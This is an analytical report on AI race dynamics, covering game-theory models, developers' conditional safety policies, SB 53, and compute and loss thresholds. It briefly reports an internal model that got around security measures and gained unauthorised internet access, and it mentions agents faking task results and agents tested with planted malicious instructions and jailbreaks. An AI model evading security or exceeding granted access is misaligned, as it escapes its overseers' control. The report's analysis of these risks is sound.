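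A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all *n* teams have the same safety level, and one of them lowers its own by a small amount *x*. Its chance of winning rises by *x*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *x* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. The cost is the added danger in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is *x*/*n*. Teams have no reason to change their safety level when the gain equals the cost:

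*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With *μ* = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Probability of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. A larger *μ* makes it safer, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting precautions. Information can also make the race more dangerous, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. With two teams and enmity *e* = 1, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their capabilities.

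A common safety level lowers every team's score by the same amount, so their order does not change. This holds whether the level is 0.1 or 1, so here too fairness does not determine how strict the standard is. But unlike the bankers, the teams would all choose the higher level. With two teams and *e* = 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.25 without a rule and 0.5 if both are completely safe. They would still need enforcement, because a team that secretly lowered its safety level to about 0.82 would raise its expected payoff to 0.54.

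The model makes complete safety look easier to agree on than it would be in practice. In the model, precautions hurt a team only by setting it back against its rivals, so no team loses anything if every team takes them. Real safeguards also take money and delay the benefits of a new AI system.

### How much does fear of disaster help?

No team in this model would rather have a disaster than see a rival succeed, yet the teams may still cut their precautions. How much they cut depends on how much worse a disaster is than losing. Suppose a team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −*D*. On the model's scale, its enmity is then 1 / (1 + *D*). With five teams and *μ* = 1, the safety level is 0.2 if *D* is 0 and 0.4 if *D* is 1. If *D* is 4, all five teams choose complete safety without any agreement.

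The first game changes in a similar way if the players are two frontier developers choosing between strict and lax safeguards. Suppose each lax developer adds a risk of disaster, with an expected loss of *L* for each of the two developers.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is strict | 3, 3 | −*L*, 4 − *L* |
| A is lax | 4 − *L*, −*L* | 2 − 2*L*, 2 − 2*L* |

If *L* is below 1, the developers are still in a prisoner's dilemma and need an enforceable rule. If *L* is above 2, each does best with strict safeguards whatever the other does, and they hardly need a rule. Between 1 and 2, each wants to match the other's safeguards, whether strict or lax, so each mainly needs good evidence of what the other is doing.

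In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield list five things that make companies in such a dilemma more likely to cooperate. Four correspond to payoffs in the original game: gaining more from being careful together (the 3), losing less by being careful alone (the 0), gaining less from being the only careless one (the 4), and suffering more when everyone is careless (the 2). The fifth is trust that others will cooperate.

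Trust is not enough by itself in this game, because a developer that is certain its rival will be strict still gets 4 by being lax and only 3 by being strict. But if customers or insurers punished careless developers, so that being lax against a strict rival yielded 2.5 instead of 4, a developer would choose strict safeguards if it thought its rival was more than 80% likely to do the same. If being the only strict developer also yielded 1 instead of 0, that threshold would fall to 67%.

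Newer models differ on which of these situations AI developers and their governments are in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats competition between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines each economy's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of the other's, so a country that pauses alone always loses. The paper argues that governments will give more weight to being overtaken, which could happen soon, than to losing control of AI later. But its measure of security has no term for disaster, so the model could not show governments choosing restraint out of fear.

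*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes that term. In its model, two states each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or race towards it with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe can be larger than the benefit of winning. If it is large enough, each state pauses out of self-interest. If it is small and the states are close together, both race. In between, there can be cases where each state will pause if it trusts the other to, as in the game when *L* is between 1 and 2.

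They also find a case in which the leader prefers to pause but the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. A wish for equal terms would then come mainly from the leader, and the follower would have to be paid or pressured to join, as in the second game. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Governments act on their own estimate of the danger, so the same technology could lead to a race or a pause.

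In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and both firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of that knowledge. The paper compares two outcomes, all-out racing and keeping pace with safety knowledge. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, both are stable when it is intermediate, and racing is no longer stable when it is high.

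Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint can break down if the rival's response is delayed too long. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous, but teams in their model choose a safety level once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see, and the prospect of a response discourages cheating. A common standard that lasts for years is closer to that model.

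Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety knowledge grows at the same rate however fast firms develop AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing slows that growth. If developers replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to do safety research with each generation. Competition also draws staff away from that work. If so, a common speed limit would benefit the firms more than Fudenberg and Koh's model implies.

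Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule could achieve when three developers race. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A developer that speeds up improves its own chance of winning the market but bears only a third of the danger it adds. If all three speed up equally, nobody's chance of winning changes, so the best common speed for the group depends on the danger and on how impatient the developers are, not on their rivalry.

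| | Research share of computing power | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows to the common rule's pace, the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the developers would choose 50%. Comparing the rows is more informative. One developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what the common rule does, and a voluntary pledge by all three would fail because each would gain by speeding up again.

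A rule that covers only safety spending has an effect like the one Acharya found for banks. If every developer must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing developers raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would be 4% with the same safety spending and a common limit on speed.

Even the common rule in this model is the one that suits the developers best. It reflects what they would lose in a catastrophe, but not what everyone else would lose. Developers who fear a disaster may therefore ask for a real standard and still prefer a lower one than the public would.

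## Do AI developers fear being undercut, and do they ask for equal rules?

In the race models, developers cut their precautions because they fear losing to a less careful rival. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each express a version of this fear in their safety policies. The companies adopted these policies voluntarily and can rewrite them, so the policies are better evidence of what executives worry about than of what the companies would do in a crisis.

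### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and required stricter safeguards at each level. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

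Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at first allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic added a much broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then add little to the total risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The May 2025 edition still had a section on restricting deployment and further scaling.

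Anthropic dropped the general promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to achieve whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

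American bankers told Congress something similar in 1983. But they could point to business they had already lost, while Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Competition was only part of the reason for the change. In a post explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting a model from theft by the most capable governments was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Equal rules would not solve that problem, because rivals could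 not meet the standard either.

### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out what the company will do in certain competitive situations. It mostly concerns "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress.

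| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, with delays if needed |
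| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix does not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation in the regulator's dilemma. Anthropic does not commit to delaying in that situation. But in a note on its April revision, Anthropic (2026) explained that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and in the July text it added that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

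Anthropic's commitment to match careful rivals resembles the game in which each developer prefers strict safeguards if the other is strict too. The commitment is fragile because it requires strong evidence about every frontier competitor, and one secretive company could leave Anthropic without it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic has made it somewhat harder for itself to use rivals as an excuse. If it judges that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how this affected the decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, must approve the decision along with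 the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

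The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but does not set a fixed minimum. If the rival weakened its safeguards again, OpenAI could weaken its own too, as long as they stayed slightly stricter.

In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind recommended its safeguards to the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers offered similar protection. Whether Google DeepMind itself adopted them might depend on whether others did.

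The bankers said that they would lose customers under stricter rules, whereas these companies mainly say that their restraint would achieve little if someone else released an equally dangerous model. But that argument matters only if safeguards are costly, because a company has no reason to drop a safeguard that costs it nothing.

### What safeguards cost in money, use and time

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had introduced its third level of safeguards on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It expected that the same might not be true of higher levels.

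Some of the most precise figures concern classifiers, filters that check users' requests and a model's answers for help with weapons. Anthropic researchers reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) that their filters increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, or about one in 260. In January 2026 Anthropic described a redesigned system that increased computing by only about 1%.

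Suppose computing makes up half the cost of serving a customer. The original filters would raise the total cost by about 12%, and the redesigned ones by 0.5%. The bank with 3% capital in the earlier example could undercut its rival by 0.30 percentage points on a loan rate of 5.60%, or about 5% of the price. A developer that skipped the original filters could have had a larger price advantage than that bank, but one that skipped the redesigned filters would save very little.

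So engineers can make a safeguard much cheaper within a year, which nobody could do for bank equity. But these figures cover only one safeguard. They exclude the costs of staff, testing and protection against theft, which outsiders can't easily estimate.

Delay is probably the larger worry. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), a report on chief executive Dario Amodei's defence of the company's record. It also turned away companies under Chinese control. A delay that long could erase the lead of a developer less than four months ahead of its closest rival. Yet Anthropic was still at the forefront of AI in November 2026, according to the Axios article *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

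One reason may be that a developer can use a model in its own research while customers wait for it. Delaying a release loses revenue but need not slow work on the next model. Amodei announced a different kind of delay in November 2026. Each time Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable. If it trained three such models a year, the waits would total 42 days, or about 12% of the year. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the waits, so less than 12% of a year's progress would be lost.

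In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also writes that when new employees chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice, he says. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it can counteract the pressure to cut safeguards, which he accepts is real.

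There is some support for this beyond Amodei's own account. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies added filters against biological weapons. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the race to the top goes far enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which pushes others to go faster, and that it could still set an example on safety from second place. Job applicants may also tell Anthropic what they think it wants to hear, and so give its rivals a false idea of what matters in recruitment.

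### Do less careful models win customers?

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

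They also tested agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) by planting malicious instructions in the material the agents read. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American models.

This is strong evidence that safeguards differed, but it does not show that weak safeguards gave DeepSeek a price advantage. The same evaluation found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. DeepSeek also publishes its models' parameters, so customers can run and alter the models themselves, which probably explains their appeal better than weak safeguards do. Similarly, Japanese banks in the 1980s did have thinner capital, but this explained only part of their growth.

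That evaluation is a poor guide to the gap in late 2026, because the models it tested are all old now and the Commerce Department wants American companies to win customers from Chinese ones. It does show that a rival with weaker safeguards is not necessarily cheaper.

Some precautions also help to sell a model. A company that asks an agent to fix its software does not want the agent to fake the result, so a developer can earn money by preventing this. But customers gain nothing directly from a filter that stops someone else from making a weapon, or from a delay while the developer checks whether it can control a model. The developer bears the cost of these safeguards mainly for other people's benefit, as a bank does when it holds more capital than its shareholders would like. These are the safeguards a rival would be most likely to skip.

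### Slowing down without a common rule

Both leading American companies have nevertheless accepted some delay. In September 2026, OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model until at least January, and said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Lotz reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively.

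News reports differ on what Anthropic stopped. Lotz describes a delay to pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference affects what Anthropic loses, since a training delay holds up future models, while a release pause gives up revenue from finished ones. Anthropic's spokesperson had mentioned delays to pre-training a few days earlier, which supports Lotz's version, though the company may have done both.

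*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, found that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

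Employees who knew about these models feared that executives would still choose profit over safety. They have inside knowledge, but Axios did not name them, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. The companies' statements commit them to very little, because a developer that "may" slow down can also decide not to.

These delays show that a developer will sometimes hold back without a common rule, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so for long. Both companies are among the leading developers, both slowed down in the same autumn, and the announced delays last months rather than years. This fits the game in which a disaster would be bad enough that each developer would hold back if the other did, though neither would want to do so alone.

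It is also somewhat unclear what counts as holding back. Employees have debated whether the companies should keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company also has to train and use it safely. A company could stop selling its best model but still use it to build the next one. Its competitors would then have little reason to slow down, even if they believed its promise not to release the model.

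### The case for California's law

Anthropic supported California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, before the state adopted it in September 2025. It argued that a legal duty would create a level playing field, and that without one, developers of increasingly powerful models might have growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, made a similar argument for making leading companies' existing voluntary promises legally binding.

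The law divides companies by the training compute of their models and by their revenue.

| Company | Main duties |
| --- | --- |
| Any frontier developer, meaning one that has trained or begun to train a model above the law's compute threshold | Publish basic information about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and not punish employees who report serious dangers |
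| A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and report to the state on risks from internal use of its models |

A frontier developer normally has 15 days to report a critical incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company in the larger category can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

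The law requires a large developer to write and follow its own plan, but does not state how strong the safeguards must be. The developer may later weaken the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A similar banking law would let each bank choose its own capital ratio, as long as it published the figure and kept to it.

SB 53 therefore makes disclosure more equal, but not safeguards. It removes any advantage from hiding risks or quietly breaking a published plan. A developer can still gain by writing a less demanding plan than its rivals, but it must publish that plan. The law probably cost Anthropic little, since the company already published most of this information.

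The companies' later requests went further. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasted the speed of AI with the slowness of political institutions. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted the government to require tests for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, which would go beyond President Trump's executive order.

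By November he was proposing a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. A speed limit would come much closer to setting a common minimum than SB 53 does. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators, and the 14-day wait is its first attempt at a speed limit.

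OpenAI also wants common rules. In September 2026, the company called for common measurements and incident-reporting procedures in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. On the day Amodei's November essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want developers to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each further step.

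AI developers ask for equal rules, and for stricter ones than they currently face. American banks in the 1980s, by contrast, used unequal rules mainly as a reason to resist new requirements. The developers' requests are still proposals, and a company may support a strict rule more readily when it doubts that legislators will pass it.

### Do leading developers want to burden their rivals?

Critics suspect that leading AI developers want rules because rules would hurt their competitors more. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation for their own benefit, and said its campaign was harming start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million.

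Suppose complying with a law costs every company $5 million a year. That is 5% of revenue for a company with sales of $100 million, 1% for one with $500 million, and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. Without exemptions, the law would clearly favour the largest company. SB 53's revenue threshold spares the smallest company most of the cost. Most start-ups also build on other companies' models and never train one large enough for SB 53 to cover.

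The exemption for small firms is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, but a company just above the revenue threshold would still pay twenty times as large a share of its sales as the largest company. A leader's most serious competitors are also not small start-ups, so the exemption is little evidence of whether the leader hopes to restrain companies closer to its own size.

A stricter rule could favour some business models over others. Anthropic recommends that developers of dangerous models show that theft of the models' parameters would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Developers of open-weight models publish their parameters, so they could hardly comply if their models were dangerous enough to fall under such a rule. Companies that sell access to closed models, as Anthropic does, would then lose a group of competitors. The rule might still be justified, because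 nobody can recall a dangerous model once its parameters are public.

A common limit on the pace of AI development could help the leading companies too. Equal precautions would keep them ahead and deny their rivals the chance to catch up quickly. Leaders therefore have a selfish reason to support a common slowdown, even if they also sincerely fear a disaster.

Anthropic invited outside evaluators and delayed its own training before any law required it to. This is evidence against the most cynical reading, that developers want rules only to burden others, because a company with that motive could have waited. But these steps also improve Anthropic's reputation and may help it influence the eventual law.

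A rule can be good even when its supporters have mixed motives. American bankers wanted to weaken their Japanese competitors, but the accord still raised the lowest capital ratios. Large firms may also capture a rule in a different way, by obtaining a method of compliance that suits them, as the largest banks did under Basel II with their own risk models. SB 53 similarly relies on documents that the regulated companies write, so a weak plan may be a greater danger than an overly strict law.

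### Lowering American standards because China will not wait

Fear of a less careful rival can also lead people to argue for fewer safeguards. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to suspend enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that differing state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. They offered no federal safety law in exchange, and Amodei publicly opposed the plan. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

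In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The White House and its allies in Congress renewed the effort in June 2026. Mowshowitz notes that newer proposals at least offer some federal regulation in return.

According to Lotz, states still led AI regulation at the end of November 2026. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and calls for new restrictions on AI development were growing. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also opposes letting companies escape liability for harm just because they complied with the law.

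The Basel accord set a floor, since any country could require its banks to hold more than 8% capital. A federal ceiling on state AI rules would also give American companies equal terms, and would spare them the cost of complying with different state laws. But if the federal rule were weak, the companies would all be held to the same low standard, like banks that all had 3% capital.

The 1983 Act made it hard to ask for looser bank capital requirements, but no federal law does the same for AI safeguards. State laws such as SB 53 come closest. If a federal law overrode them without adequately replacing them, it would be easier to respond to Chinese competition by lowering American standards.

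The strength of the argument about China depends on the rule. SB 53 mainly requires large companies to publish plans, assess risks and report incidents, which seems unlikely to reduce their lead over China much. The argument is more persuasive against a speed limit on frontier research, because the purpose of such a limit is to slow American developers.

Amodei partly accepts the concern. He thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But according to Mowshowitz's summary of the essay, Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

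This approach would protect the American lead but would not persuade China to adopt the same safeguards. It can work while the lead is large. If Chinese developers nearly caught up, the same reasoning would favour weaker American precautions, much as Anthropic's commitment to delay its own models lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

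## What could be measured and made equal among AI developers?

Governments can hold competitors to the same standard only if they have a way to compare them. Developing one for banks took years because countries defined capital differently, even though a bank's capital and assets both appear in its accounts.

### How the Basel Committee made capital comparable

The Committee's 1983 framework for comparing banks sorted capital into five tiers. For each tier, Tamura lists the countries whose own systems left it out.

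| Tier | Form of capital | Countries that did not count it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ordinary shares, non-redeemable preference shares, retained profits | None |
| 2 | Undisclosed reserves | Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Sweden, United States |
| 3 | Revaluation reserves (increases in the value of assets the bank already owns) | Canada, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, United States |
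| 4 | General provisions against losses | Germany |
| 5 | Subordinated debt, up to half of the other four tiers | Germany, Italy, Japan |

The Committee could calculate a strict ratio from tier 1 alone, a generous one from all five tiers, or something in between. Suppose bank A has tier 1 capital worth 5% of its assets and no other capital, while bank B has 3% in tier 1 and another 4% in revaluation reserves. A looks stronger on the strict ratio (5% to 3%), but B looks stronger on the generous one (7% to 5%). Supervisors who disagreed about revaluation reserves could still agree on these figures and see exactly what they disagreed about. Japan's unrealised gains on shares raised much the same question in 1987.

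The Committee could also extend the framework, as it did by adding a tier when banks began in 1984 to issue instruments that mixed features of debt and shares. Members knew that comparing banks would not by itself bring national rules closer together, but they kept convergence as a long-term goal.

AI developers have no equivalent of a bank's balance sheet. A good measure for them would rise with the danger, and outsiders would be able to check it. Holding every developer to the same level should also remove the advantage one could gain by skipping precautions.

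### Training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the measure that legislators have mostly chosen. An auditor can estimate it from a few quantities:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A developer with 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, needs about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. With 100,000 chips it needs 29 days. An auditor can compare the developer's figures with its chip purchases, electricity use and computer logs. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with staff of Google DeepMind, lists the attractions of compute as a measure: developers roughly allocate it before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures are comparable across companies.

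The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10^26. Both thresholds trigger duties without limiting how much compute a developer may use.

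The California threshold already misses some of the most capable models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. If California counts operations as Anthropic does, those models fall outside SB 53's duty to publish information about each new frontier model.

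Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute required falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 / 6^*t* operations after *t* years.

| Years later | Operations needed | Position relative to the thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
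| 0 | 10^26 | At California's, above the EU's |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | Below California's, above the EU's |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | Below both |

The model drops below the EU threshold after about 15 months, although it is no less dangerous. The sixfold rate is uncertain, and *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives an estimate ten times higher, at which the model would fall below both thresholds within a year. One commenter objected that this estimate depends on including a few models whose developers used compute very inefficiently.

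Legislators could lower the thresholds as efficiency improves, but they would have to do it often. The main international bodies for technical standards typically revise a standard every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024). If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a compute threshold would be out of date by a factor of almost 7,800 after five years. A falling threshold would also cover more small companies over time, since training a model of a given capability would keep getting cheaper.

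A count of operations also doesn't measure how useful each one is. When the EU drafted its law, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, took up 90 to 99% of training compute. Developers have since put much more compute into later stages of training. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which probably had the same base model and less than 10% more training compute. The extra training, together with more computing time for each answer, raised the score on a test of graduate-level science from 48% to 77%.

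Counts of training compute leave out some of the compute that makes a model capable. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". An early student model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Regulators usually count only the student's training, so a developer could distil a dangerous model and stay under the threshold. A bank does something similar when it moves loans to a separate company but keeps the risk. A developer can also make a finished model more capable without adding training compute, by giving it tools or letting it run longer on each question.

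A common cap on training compute would still favour the company with the most efficient methods, much as a common capital ratio favoured banks that could raise equity cheaply. But a careless company could no longer get ahead simply by training on more chips.

### How well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). It is pre-training loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

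loss = average of −ln *p* over all the tokens

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

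OpenAI's figures suggest that measuring loss can provide information that measuring compute does not. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026).

Developers would first have to agree on how to calculate the loss. Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −ln *p* of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, so the second seems to have reached Pachocki's range.

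Developers measure loss differently, which is like the disagreement over what counts as capital but much easier to settle. They could divide total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens and test all models on the same text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an independent body could prepare that text fairly easily. For now, each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare only how quickly the figures fall.

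Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The paper includes Anthropic's loss curve but finds three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Developers can also alter the loss figure by changing how they train or test. And a limit on loss would lead them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the paper, gives figures for four OpenAI models.

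| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on a capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still build a much more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

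A developer could also make its loss look worse on purpose. In an example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable. Its loss would still be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to any word containing Z. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but they would have to examine the developer's training methods and data to find subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because a number is harder to manipulate than a written argument that a model is safe.

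They worry more that, during the pause, researchers would keep discovering better training methods that their company could not yet use. A thief could pass those methods to a rival, or the company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. Anthropic has raised a similar concern, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

Kaplan would instead combine several measures: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic intends to share data on these measures with OpenAI and other developers. The last two measures relate more directly to the danger Kaplan has in mind, AI that improves itself without human oversight, but they are harder for an outsider to check.

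### Capability indices

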